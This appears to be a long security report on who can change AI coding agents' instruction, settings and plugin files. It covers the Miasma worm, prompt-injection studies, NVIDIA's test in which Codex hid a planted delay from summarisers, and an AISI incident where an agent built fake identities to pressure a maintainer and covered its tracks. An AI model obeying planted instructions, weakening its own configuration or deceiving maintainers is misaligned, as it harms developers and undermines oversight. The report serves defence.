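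| What the commit added or changed | Who or what would start the program |
|---|---|
| Hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI | The harness, at the start of a session |
| A rule for Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent | The model, if it followed the instruction |
| A task for Visual Studio Code | The editor, when someone opened the folder |
| A replaced test command | A developer or CI job running the tests |

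Downloading an affected repository was safe, but opening it in one of these tools could run the malware. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most of these tools first ask the user to trust the folder, but that developers often accept without reading the question.

SafeDep used GitHub's code search to find 123 repositories with the planted Claude Code and Gemini CLI hooks, although its later article gives 121. The real number may be higher because the search covers only default branches. One affected repository was Microsoft's `durabletask`, where SafeDep says the attacker used a token stolen from a real contributor and backdated the commit to 2020. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity found the same contributor's account had been used in a May attack on the `durabletask` package. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers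 compromised them* reports that the attackers had reused the same credentials. If that is right, replacing those credentials after the May attack would have prevented the June one.

Seventy-three of Microsoft's repositories were taken offline in response to Miasma, though news reports often give this as the number infected. OpenSourceMalware, which published the list, found that repositories were shut down according to organisation and ownership, including projects with no obvious connection to the compromised team. Microsoft told The Hacker News only that it had temporarily removed "some repositories" while it investigated potentially malicious content. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* describes the exact extent of the breach as unclear.

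Branch protection would have helped against some versions of the worm. The version Microsoft analysed skipped default and protected branches and wrote to the others. In the repositories SafeDep studied, the attacker pushed directly to the main branch. Requiring another person's approval would have stopped those pushes if the rule also applied to the token's owner. But a sole maintainer has nobody else to approve changes, so restricting the token is more practical. A token limited to one repository would not have let the attacker write to all five.

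SafeDep thinks a script probably reused a stolen personal token, but it has not confirmed how the attacker got in or whether a workflow made the commits. The author name on the commits doesn't show whether a workflow made them, because anyone making a commit can enter the name of GitHub's automation. An attacker can also add or omit an AI co-author line, so the markers in Zarzycki's census aren't reliable evidence of who made a hostile change.

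Repository rules can't stop the Miasma worm from changing files elsewhere on a developer's machine. According to Tenable, another security firm, the worm also searches the user's home folder for AI tools' settings files and adds a hook that runs at the start of every session. That hook keeps running even if the team removes the malicious files from every repository. Other attackers could use the worm too, because on 9 June someone published what they claimed was its full toolkit, with support for attacking 15 coding agents, according to Dataminr (2026).

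### Asking a bot for a change and then approving it

Legitimate bots can weaken review without anyone stealing a credential. Suppose Eli wants to change `CLAUDE.md`, and his company requires one approval. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but if Eli asks a bot to write the change and open the pull request, the bot is the author. Eli can then approve the change himself, and no one else has to review it.

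GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent. In July 2025, when Copilot's agent was still in preview, GitHub didn't let people approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. By May 2026, GitHub let people approve a pull request they had asked Copilot for, but didn't count that approval towards the required number. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* also says that another reviewer has to approve the pull request before they can merge it. So if Eli asks Copilot for the change, he still needs a colleague to approve it.

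The May wording applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. Suppose Eli did that, and Dana then told Copilot in a comment to add another line. Dana didn't ask for the pull request, so her approval may count even though she would be approving her own addition. The rule that someone else must approve the latest push may not prevent this, since Copilot made the push. If two approvals were required, someone besides Dana would also have to approve the change.

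Other bots may have no such protection. A company might have an app that writes a pull request whenever an employee describes a change in a chat message. GitHub records the app as the author and may have no record of who sent the message. The company can have the app name the requester in the pull request, but GitHub will still accept that person's approval unless the company adds its own check.

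Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have also been able to let Copilot's code review submit approvals that count towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. An approval lapses when someone pushes new commits, and administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. In August, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Neither announcement rules out Copilot approving a change that Copilot wrote.

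In the company where 40 people have write access, the number who could change the agent files on their own would depend on these settings. The table does not cover edits to colleagues' pull requests.

| Who writes and approves | One approval from anyone with write access | Approval from a code owner |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 5 | 5 |
| A bot writes the change, and the requester's approval counts | 40 | 9 |
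| Copilot writes the change, and the requester's approval doesn't count | 5 | 5 |
| A person writes the change, and Copilot may approve agent files | 40 | 5 |

In the second row, the four code owners are counted with the five administrators because each owner can ask the bot for a change and then approve it. In the last row, each of the 40 can act without a colleague only if Copilot approves the change. Requiring a code owner's approval should still stop those who are neither code owners nor administrators, since only people and teams can be code owners.

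Copilot might turn down a bad change that a tired colleague would have let through. But the reviewing agents that Isbarov and colleagues tested, which did not include Copilot, often followed instructions planted in the pull request. Ben can disregard an agent's review when it is only advice, but if its approval counts, a misled agent can satisfy the rule that was meant to have someone else check the change. Administrators who want Copilot to approve routine changes can exclude agent files, CODEOWNERS and workflow files from the paths it may approve.

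## Can an agent rewrite its own configuration?

A coding agent needs write access to the project folder, which usually holds the files that set the agent's instructions and permissions. Unless the harness or the operating system restricts writes to these files, the agent can edit them as easily as it edits code. Anyone who can influence what the agent reads may then be able to change its configuration.

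Suppose Chloe, who has no permissions in `shop`, files an issue about a slow test. In it, she also asks for a line in `AGENTS.md` saying that agents should skip the payment tests. Ben tells his agent to fix the issue, and the agent adds the line along with the fix. The operating system allows the edit because the agent runs under Ben's account and Ben may edit the file. Chloe has effectively edited the file using Ben's permissions. In computer security, a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of someone who lacks it has long been called a confused deputy.

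How far such an edit spreads depends on the file.

| File the agent edits | Sessions that load the change | Who might notice it |
|---|---|---|
| `AGENTS.md` or `.claude/settings.json` in the project | Ben's, and his colleagues' once somebody merges it | Ben when he commits, then a reviewer |
| `.claude/settings.local.json` | Ben's, in this project | Ben |
| `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md` or `~/.claude/settings.json` | Ben's, in every project | Ben |

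Branch protection and code owners can keep an edit in the first row from reaching Ana. They don't protect Ben, because his next session loads the files on his own disk whether or not he has committed them. An edit to a settings file can also affect a session already running.

### How text gains a stronger role or a wider scope

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while they were still disclosing the flaws to vendors. All eight kept instruction files in the project folder, so an attacker who could write to the folder could instruct the agent. Seven loaded the files without notifying the user. The researchers found 15 security issues. By combining some of them, they were able, without user approval, to run commands of their choice in five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine in four. They acknowledged that it is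 a strong assumption that the attacker already controls the project folder.

Li and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2026 and asked how text from a web page or a tool could get into the configuration. They call this context privilege escalation and define it with their triple of content, role and scope. An attacker controls a source S₁ = (s₁, ρ₁, σ₁) and gets the agent to copy its content into another source S₂ = (s₂, ρ₂, σ₂), where s₂ is the same as s₁ or similar. There are two kinds:

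- Message-role escalation, where ρ₁ < ρ₂. The text gains a role that the model has learned to give more weight.
- Cross-scope escalation, where σ₁ < σ₂. The text lasts longer or reaches more projects.

If Ben uses Codex, Chloe's request changes both the role of her text and how long it lasts. When the agent fetches the issue with a tool, her text has the tool role and disappears at the end of the session. Once the text is in `AGENTS.md`, it has the user role, and every later session in the project loads it.

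The researchers describe 16 ways to do this. Seven use the many places harnesses load text from, two use the tags that separate one source from another in the context, and seven use the rules by which a harness chooses and refreshes its files. Some of these ways don't require editing an existing file. For example, Codex loads `AGENTS.override.md` in place of `AGENTS.md` if both exist, so an agent can replace the project's instructions by creating the override file. The CODEOWNERS file shown earlier for `shop` wouldn't cover that new file, because its pattern matches only `AGENTS.md`. Kimi CLI looks for skills in a fixed list of folders and ignores the later ones if an earlier one exists, so an agent can switch off a project's skills by creating an empty folder that comes earlier in the list.

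Li and colleagues built a tool to count the ways an attacker could get text to the model in the twelve harnesses. It identified 463 sources of context and set aside those whose content an attacker couldn't freely choose. It then placed a random string in each of the others, ran the harness and checked whether the string reached the model. This confirmed 282 sources, which Li and colleagues call vulnerable, although they include ordinary features such as `CLAUDE.md`, which is supposed to reach the model. Only 68 of the 282 are instruction or memory files. Another 97 are entries in settings files, 79 belong to skills, MCP servers and similar components, and 38 come from the environment, such as file names and recent commit messages. A team that protects only its instruction files therefore leaves most of these sources unprotected.

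The tool then paired each weaker source with every stronger one, which gave 1,761 paths. Of these, 940 raise only the role, 640 raise only the scope and 181 raise both. The tool tested each path in two runs. In the first, the weaker source contained an instruction for the agent to copy some text into the stronger one. For the second, the tool deleted the original instruction and started the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the copied text loaded on 1,315 paths, and the agent obeyed it on 1,034. Claude Code obeyed it on 40 of its 51 paths with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 31 with Claude Opus 4.6.

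These counts are weak evidence of how often a real attack would work. The copied text contained a harmless instruction, such as to run a script that prints a greeting, and a model might refuse a request that looked dangerous. One harness, OpenClaw, also accounts for 468 of the paths. But the tool used simple wording, and Li and colleagues think a skilled attacker could open more paths than it found.

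The most direct way for an agent to expand what it can do is to edit its settings files. Ten of the twelve harnesses could edit their own settings when the user had switched on automatic approval. Claude Code and Aider, an open-source agent, still asked the user first. In some harnesses, an edited settings file can allow more commands, add a hook or declare an MCP server, and the harness may act on the changes at the next launch. An attacker can therefore use text in a web page to get a program to run on the developer's machine.

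### What vendors have changed

Li and colleagues reported their findings to all twelve vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and the makers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the risk. The measurements above were taken on the older versions.

Codex also limits who can write to its configuration in two ways. First, if a user marks a project as untrusted, Codex skips the settings, hooks, rules and skills in the project's `.codex` folder, according to *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (2026), an article for users of Codex's command-line version. This helps against files that arrive with a repository, but it helps Ben less because he maintains `shop` and therefore trusts it.

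The second protection is a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a program. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) reports that the command-line version by default lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks its network access. The agent therefore can't change the user's settings file in the home folder. This stops text from moving from the project level up to the user level, but text can still move from the session into the project because the project's files remain writable. An organisation can close part of that gap with a central file of requirements that project settings can't override.

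It isn't possible to say how many of the 2025 flaws vendors have since repaired, because Lee and colleagues didn't name the agents.

### When an issue asks for the edit

An agent that can edit its settings might still refuse to. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested how often agents carry out harmful requests hidden in software issues. They turned six genuine issues from two Python projects into 696 malicious versions, varying the request and where it appeared, such as in the issue itself, a comment or an attached PDF. They gave each version to six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the harmful action in 2,776 runs (66.5%), according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*.

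One of the four kinds of request was for the agent to edit its own configuration, such as `CLAUDE.md` or the Codex settings file, to turn off safety prompts or loosen the sandbox. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* gives the results for each kind.

| What the issue asked the agent to do | Runs in which it did so |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised package | 96.6% |
| Weaken its own configuration | 84.7% |
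| Create a hidden script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Start an excessive number of processes | 24.9% |

*IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* attributes the 84.7% figure to the agents having permission to write to their own settings files. Perhaps the models also treated edits to these files as routine, since developers often ask for them.

When agents refused, the refusal came from the model. In 82.9% of the 1,400 runs that ended safely, the model declined the request, and in the other 17.1% it distrusted the place where the request appeared. No agent's software blocked anything, although the paper's abstract attributes the refusals only "almost entirely" to the models. Results also varied widely by model. Across all four kinds of request, the attacks succeeded in 84.8% of runs with GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% with GPT-5.4 and 41.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Hyrax (2026)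 reports that Cursor running Sonnet 4.6 had the same 41.1% rate as Claude Code.

By contrast, when Isbarov and colleagues put instructions into the descriptions of pull requests and issues, six of their nine models refused all of them. The two studies used different models and attacks, but the task may also explain part of the gap. In *IssueTrojanBench*, the developer had asked the agent to resolve the issue, so a request inside it looked like part of the job.

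Promptfoo warns against reading the 66.5% as a rate for real issues. All the versions come from six originals, and the researchers used only one task prompt. The models are also older now, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.4's retirement from Codex for the end of August 2026. The benchmark left out the command-line version of Codex, whose sandbox might have stopped some of the attacks.

### A dependency that writes AGENTS.md

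An attacker can also have another program write the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. The team wrote a small program and a library for it to use. The library checked whether it was running in a Codex environment and, if so, wrote a new `AGENTS.md` into the project.

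A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library created the file, and Codex followed the instructions in it. Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and, in a comment, asked AI summarisers not to mention the delay, so that the pull request's description would match the developer's request.

NVIDIA states that the attacker needs a compromised dependency and therefore already runs code in the project. According to a summary that NVIDIA labels as AI-generated on the same page, OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it doesn't significantly increase the risk already posed by any compromised dependency.

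OpenAI is right about how the attacker gets in. A library that can write to `AGENTS.md` can usually write to the source code too, so it could have added the delay without Codex. A compromised library on a developer's machine can do much worse, as the Miasma worm did when it stole credentials.

NVIDIA has the stronger argument about what happens afterwards. The agent had no internet access in the test environment, so a malicious library would have had few ways to affect anything outside. But the agent's pull request leaves the environment and reaches the reviewer as the agent's work on a task a colleague requested. If somebody also commits the new `AGENTS.md`, the instructions remain after the team removes the library. A team that treats the incident as an ordinary bad dependency might remove the package but leave the configuration unchanged.

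The weakness was the build's write access to the agent's files. A build has to write its own output but rarely needs to write an agent's instructions. NVIDIA recommends pinning exact dependency versions, protecting `AGENTS.md` against changes and monitoring it for unexpected ones. A reviewer who read the code rather than the description would also have seen the delay.

### Is "do not edit this file" a control?

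A team might try to prevent this with a written instruction. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* recommends adding a rule to `AGENTS.md` that forbids the agent to modify its configuration files.

Yan calls `CLAUDE.md` a write-only channel for security, because a developer who writes a rule there gets no feedback on whether anything will enforce it. Claude Code's deny rules can match a tool and a path, so a flat ban on editing one named file should be among the few written rules that a built-in control can enforce. A rule such as "edit this file only if a maintainer has asked" is harder to enforce, because the harness can't check whether a maintainer asked.

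In experiments, written rules have changed agents' behavior, but not reliably in the intended way. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents in repositories that contained malicious files. Written security rules made the agents warn the user more often, but the confidence intervals for the attacks' success rates with and without the rules overlapped. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

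*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rule with an enforced one more directly. Dhuri, an independent researcher, registered his hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment. He wrote a 278-word rules file and ran agents with this file, with a neutral file of the same length, or with no file. He turned off permission prompts to test the rules file without them.

Three agents faced four situations that could lead them to cross a boundary. In the first, an approved service refused a request, and the documentation mentioned an older route marked "do not use". The second placed an expired credential next to a powerful token and a destructive command. The third planted an instruction in material the agent had to read, and the fourth recommended a package that did not exist. For the first three situations, Dhuri built a gate, a non-AI filter that blocked and logged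 forbidden requests to a mock service.

| File in the repository | Gate | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules file | Yes | 45 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral file | No | 45 | 7 | 7 |

Agents rarely tried to cross the boundary, doing so in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, all by OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The gate blocked all 11 of their requests. In the runs without a gate, the mock service itself rejected the request in three of the seven cases.

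The difference in the table, 3 attempts against 2, is too small to show whether the rules file changed anything. A mistake in Dhuri's script also kept the gate on in every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so nobody knows how those agents would have behaved without the gate. The only hint that the file mattered came from OpenCode, which used a token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file but tried to use one in only one of five runs with it. The gate blocked that attempt.

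The rules file did affect ordinary work. Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without it and 67.7% with it, because it followed a line in the file that called for a feature the tasks hadn't requested. The other three agents gave priority to another line, which told them to do exactly what the task asked. The same text therefore led agents to act differently, which is a weakness in a security control.

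None of Dhuri's boundaries was a configuration file, so his rate of 5 in 90 doesn't estimate how often agents rewrite their own rules. It also seems to conflict with the 84.7% in *IssueTrojanBench*, probably because most of Dhuri's agents encountered a temptation to cross a boundary during legitimate work, whereas the benchmark's agents were given an issue that included a request for the edit. A team that looks only at ordinary sessions could conclude that its written rule works when nobody has yet given the agent a reason to break it.

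Enforced rules have gaps too, and they depend on what the control covers.

| Control on `AGENTS.md` | Agent's editing tool | Shell command run by the agent | Dependency during a build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence forbidding edits | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | No effect |
| A deny rule for the editing tool | Blocked | May get through | No effect |
| A sandbox in which the file is read-only | Blocked if the tool runs inside the sandbox | Blocked | Blocked if the build runs inside the sandbox |
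| A separate system account that can't write to the file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if the build uses that account |

In practice, some tools run outside the sandbox. Li and colleagues list built-in tools of this kind among their 16 routes, and the flaw that Microsoft found in Anthropic's action was of the same type. Hooks can have a similar gap. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* reports that, as of August 2026, a Codex hook that inspected commands before they ran covered only shell commands, so the agent could still change the file with its patch tool. OpenAI may have changed this since, and a team that relies on such a hook can check by asking the agent to edit the file.

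### Edits that people want

Blocking every edit would also remove features that developers use. Gemini CLI has a tool that saves information to `GEMINI.md` so that the user doesn't have to repeat it in each session. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent write new skills for themselves, which both projects advertise, according to Li and colleagues. When Ben changes the command that runs the tests, he may well ask his agent to update `AGENTS.md` in the same commit. Zarzycki's census suggests that such edits are common.

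A team can keep most of the benefit by separating notes from rules. The agent may write to a notes file, but the instruction files, settings and hooks are read-only during its sessions. The agent can propose the wording of a rule change in its reply, and a person can make the edit. Ben would spend a minute on each rule change he wants, which seems acceptable for files that can start programs or remove a safeguard.

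Notes can still carry an attacker's instructions, because the model reads them too. Giving saved notes a weak role would help, but teams can't do this through file permissions, and current harnesses tend to give them a strong one. Of the 282 sources that Li and colleagues confirmed, 183 enter the context in the system role. The researchers ask vendors to publish a list of every source their harness loads, with its role and scope, so that users can at least see how much weight their notes will get.

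Where an agent keeps its notes also affects the risk. In two of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied, memory was outside the project folder, where an attacker who controlled only the project's files couldn't reach it. But if the agent itself writes to that memory, a misleading note from one project can affect Ben's work on all his others. The note will never appear in a pull request, so only Ben could find it. Notes kept inside the project affect fewer sessions, and if the team commits them, a colleague has a chance to object.

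## How do open-source contributions, forks and shared packages add more writers?

An agent's configuration often includes text and programs from people outside the organisation that runs it, few of whom appear in the repository's list of roles. Public projects accept changes from strangers, developers build products on forks of other people's code, and teams install skills and tool servers that others publish.

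### How a contributor becomes a maintainer

A maintainer of an open-source project is allowed to accept changes to it. Most newcomers start by submitting a pull request, as Chloe did to correct the README. Ben, a maintainer, merged her correction, but this gave her no permissions, so a maintainer must also decide whether to accept her next pull request.

If Chloe keeps sending good changes, Ana and Ben may offer her write permission so that she can share the work. She can then approve and merge other people's pull requests, including those that change `AGENTS.md`. An administrator only has to add her account, and Ana and Ben may know nothing about her except the code she has sent.

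Write permission also gives Chloe a way around required approval. She can't approve her own pull request, but `shop` is public, so anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change. She could propose one from a second account and approve it from her first. A public project often can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, though a company that issues accounts to its own staff has much less of this problem. Ana and Ben could require a code owner's approval for changes to the agent files and leave Chloe off the list of owners, but they would then have to review all those changes themselves.

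Projects with few maintainers have the weakest review. A sole maintainer can't require a second person's approval without stopping all work, and may be reviewing contributions after a day at a paid job. The first reliable helper is very welcome, and nobody else is there to question the maintainer's decision to trust that person.

### xz Utils, 2021 to 2024

Someone exploited this situation in xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021 a person using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 several other accounts, which nobody has publicly linked to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was slow and pressed him to add a maintainer. Collin replied that xz was a hobby project, that his health had limited what he could do, and that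 Jia Tan might take a bigger role.

By early 2023 Jia Tan was merging changes directly and publishing releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through their remote-login service. Part of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the archive that Linux distributions downloaded to build the software, so people who read the repository couldn't have found the script.

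Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in xz, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, nearly five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test versions and frequently updated editions of Linux distributions.

Jia Tan had permission to merge and release, so no access rule failed in the ordinary sense. The weakness was that one person could assemble and publish a release alone. If an automated job had built the archive from the repository, and changing that job had required someone else's approval, Jia Tan would have had to put the activating script in the repository, where others could see it. The disguised test data would probably have gone unnoticed anyway.

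The attack did not involve AI, but a trusted maintainer of a skill or MCP server could use the same method. The published package could contain an instruction that the public repository lacks, so a team that reads the repository before installing the package would miss it.

### An AI agent puts pressure on a maintainer, July 2026

Jia Tan worked on xz for more than two years before releasing the backdoor. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent attempted something similar within days.

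The agents in the test had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, opened a pull request, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in an isolated environment.

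AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included attempts to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent also left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

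The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. It found no similar activity outside testing, so the incident doesn't show how often maintainers will face this.

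The case shows that one program can now act as both a contributor and the crowd supporting the contribution. Maintainers have less reason than before to assume that several enthusiastic comments come from different people, especially when the accounts have no history. The project was safe in this case because the maintainer judged the code itself. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, which depended on people's vigilance and had no technical barrier to stop a more capable agent.

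### A fork has its own writers

Suppose Chloe gives up on getting a feature into `shop` and turns her fork into a separate product, `shop-plus`, with Finn's help. According to GitHub's *Forks*, a public fork doesn't inherit the original's permissions, and its owner controls who has access. Chloe can therefore give Finn write access, and both can change the agent files in `shop-plus`, although neither can write to `shop`. People who switch to the fork use agent files controlled by Chloe and Finn instead of Ana and Ben, possibly without considering who the new writers are.

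Chloe's fork starts with a copy of every file, but some no longer protect anything. If the CODEOWNERS file in `shop` assigns `AGENTS.md` to a team, the copy in `shop-plus` still lists that team. The team has no write access to the fork, so GitHub assigns no owner. Chloe also has to set up branch protection again, because a fork has its own settings. Private forks, by contrast, inherit team permissions but not individual ones, so the original's owners keep more control.

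A fork doesn't get security fixes automatically either. Suppose Ana removes an allow rule from `.claude/settings.json` in `shop` because it is too broad. `shop-plus` keeps the old rule until Chloe or Finn merges Ana's change. Chloe could have a job copy every change from `shop` each night. Fixes would arrive quickly, but Ana, Ben and anyone who gets a change past them could then effectively write to `shop-plus`. If Chloe reviews each change first, she keeps control, but her users wait longer for fixes.

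Agents themselves can be forks. Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a fork of Google's Gemini CLI. When Google changes how Gemini CLI loads or labels instruction files, Qwen Code's users benefit only if its developers make a similar change. A security notice about one agent may therefore apply to another with a different name, so a team that uses a fork has to follow both projects.

If an owner deletes a public repository, its forks remain, and GitHub makes an active public fork the new parent of the others. The owners of those other forks may then be taking updates from a project that belongs to somebody else.

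### Commits that appear under the parent's name

Git identifies each commit by a hash, a long string of letters and digits that it computes from the commit's contents. GitHub's documentation often calls it a SHA, after the algorithm used to compute it. If anyone alters the commit, the hash changes, so a team that pins a dependency to a full hash gets the same files every time.

You can't tell from the hash who accepted those files. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its forks together, and it warns that a commit pushed to one of them can be accessible from the others, including the original. Chainguard's *What the fork?* explains that this shared storage lets GitHub create a fork quickly without copying everything, and lets maintainers fetch a contributor's work from their own repository. As a result, if Chloe pushes a commit to her fork, someone can ask GitHub for `shop` at that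 commit's hash and receive Chloe's files, even if Ana and Ben haven't merged them.

Chainguard, a software security company, calls a commit used in this way an imposter commit. GitHub's website shows a warning above commits that aren't on any branch of the repository, but Chainguard got no warning when it fetched one from the command line. Chainguard also found that GitHub Actions treated such a commit as part of the parent repository, so a rule that allowed only actions from trusted owners would accept it. Chainguard reported this to GitHub in September 2022, and GitHub changed its documentation. GitHub now advises people who pin an action to check that the hash comes from the action's own repository and not a fork.

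Chainguard knew of no attacks that used this method when it published its findings, but an attack on Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, used it on 19 March 2026. The details here come from BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), an early analysis that the company had not fully verified. The attacker used a stolen credential for one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The release workflow for that version pinned GitHub's standard checkout step to a full hash. The repository name was GitHub's own, but the hash belonged to an imposter commit that fetched the attacker's code. The accompanying message described the change as a correction to the pinning, so it looked like a security improvement.

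In the same attack, pinning to a commit hash would have protected some of Trivy's users. A tag such as `v0.35.0` is a readable label for a commit, and people with enough access can move it to another. The attacker moved 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, which more than 10,000 workflows use. A workflow that named a tag could have received malicious code, but one pinned to the hash of a genuine commit would have kept the old code.

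A reviewer who sees a new hash in a pull request therefore has to check whether the named project accepted that commit. The open-source workflow checker zizmor can do this by looking for the commit on the project's branches and tags. A commit on none of them needs investigation, but it isn't necessarily hostile. According to ramimac.me's *Fork Commit Detector*, it may come from an unmerged pull request, an abandoned branch or rewritten history.

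BoostSecurity believes that requiring signed commits would have blocked the Trivy attack, because both of the attacker's forged commits were unsigned. Chainguard is more cautious about signatures because people can sign with the same identity in their own forks, so a valid signature shows who made a commit but not that the parent project accepted it. Checking signatures would still have exposed the false author names used in the Trivy attack.

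The Trivy attack targeted a CI pipeline and did not involve agent configuration, but a plugin installer that fetches a GitHub repository at a given hash can receive an imposter commit in the same way unless it checks that the commit is on one of the repository's branches. If Eli opens a pull request that updates a plugin's hash, Dana will see a familiar repository name and a 40-character hash that she can't interpret.

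### Parts whose publishers can change them later

Teams import skills, plugins and MCP servers to avoid writing their own. Anyone who can publish new versions of an import is one of the agent's effective writers for as long as the agent keeps picking up those versions. What they can change without a commit in `shop` depends on how the configuration refers to the import.

| What the configuration names | Who can change what loads next |
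|---|---|
| A package without a version | Anyone who can publish the package |
| A package with an exact version | Nobody, if the registry forbids replacing a version, but the packages it depends on may still change |
| A Git branch | Anyone who can push to the branch |
| A Git tag | Anyone who can move the tag |
| A full commit hash | Nobody, provided the files don't download anything else |
| The address of a remote server | Whoever runs the server |

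Suppose `shop` uses an unpinned MCP server package that four people can publish, a skill from a branch that two people can push to, and a remote tool server that ten employees of another company can update. Only Ana and Ben have write permission in `shop`, but it now has sixteen outside writers as well. If Ana and Ben pin the package and the skill, six of the sixteen can no longer change what `shop` uses. The ten who run the remote server can still change the tools it offers and what those tools return. Red Hat (2026) points out that such a change happens without a commit, a review or a CI job.

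Publishers change their tools often, usually for ordinary reasons. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions of the MCP servers it studied had changed or disappeared by the latest versions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise to agents, two in five of them silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry keeps no versions of the tool definitions that agents rely on, so users can't easily compare the old ones with the new. Servers that changed silently had three times the odds of a serious security finding, though the changes didn't necessarily cause the problems.

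Pinning an exact version helps only until the next update, and tests may not reveal what an update adds. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 228 pairs of successive server releases to find updates that let a tool do something new and sensitive while every old call to it still worked. An automated labeller flagged 84 such changes in 20 of the pairs. Human reviewers confirmed 66 of these and found 10 more. One mobile-automation server added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools, and existing tests would still have passed after that update. The changes came from only six servers, so they are weak evidence of how common this is across all servers.

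Hereiz and colleagues counted 8,351 Claude Code plugins, 34.4% of which combined different types of component, such as skills and hooks. A team that installs a plugin for its instructions may therefore also give the publisher a way to run commands. Activity in these repositories grew 8.8-fold in the six months after Anthropic launched the marketplaces in October 2025.

### How many projects leave versions open

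*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,171 public GitHub repositories in September 2026. It classed 511 as collections of skills and 2,660 as setups, which contained at least two types of agent component. It looked for three kinds of declaration that could expose a user to a changed dependency or a hostile instruction.

| Declaration | Setups | Share of 2,660 |
|---|---|---|
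| An MCP server package without an exact version | 260 | 9.8% |
| A skill that approves broad use of tools in advance | 101 | 3.8% |
| A settings rule that allows broad execution of commands | 67 | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 409 | 15.4% |

Only 1,063 of the setups declared any MCP servers, and 24.5% of those had an unpinned package. For a team that already uses MCP, 24.5% is the more useful figure.

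In the second row, publishers can influence permissions directly, because a skill can list tools that the agent may use without asking. In Claude Code, that approval lasts until the user's next message, and deny and ask rules still apply. Ana and Ben might write careful permission rules for `shop` and then install a skill that, at least temporarily, allows more than they intended.

These percentages measure what the files declare, not whether they caused harm. Kapner and colleagues didn't run the agents, test attacks or look for victims. A team may have knowingly chosen a broad rule, and a sandbox may limit its effect. An unpinned package may stay at the same version for some time if the developer's machine has a saved copy.

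The sample isn't representative of all projects. The researchers found repositories through topic labels, curated lists and plugin marketplaces, which favour projects that advertise their agent tools, and they left out 1,633 repositories that contained only instruction files. They also didn't measure how many exposures their scanner missed. The scanner and the script meant to check it both wrongly treated certain rules for `find`, a file-search command, as dangerous. The researchers removed 62 findings because Claude Code's documentation shows that those rules don't approve the command's dangerous uses.

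### Malicious skills

Some publishers intend harm from the start. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. Most of the 157 combined several harmful techniques. The researchers labelled 632 problems in them, an average of four per skill, and 80.3% of the malicious skills had at least three.

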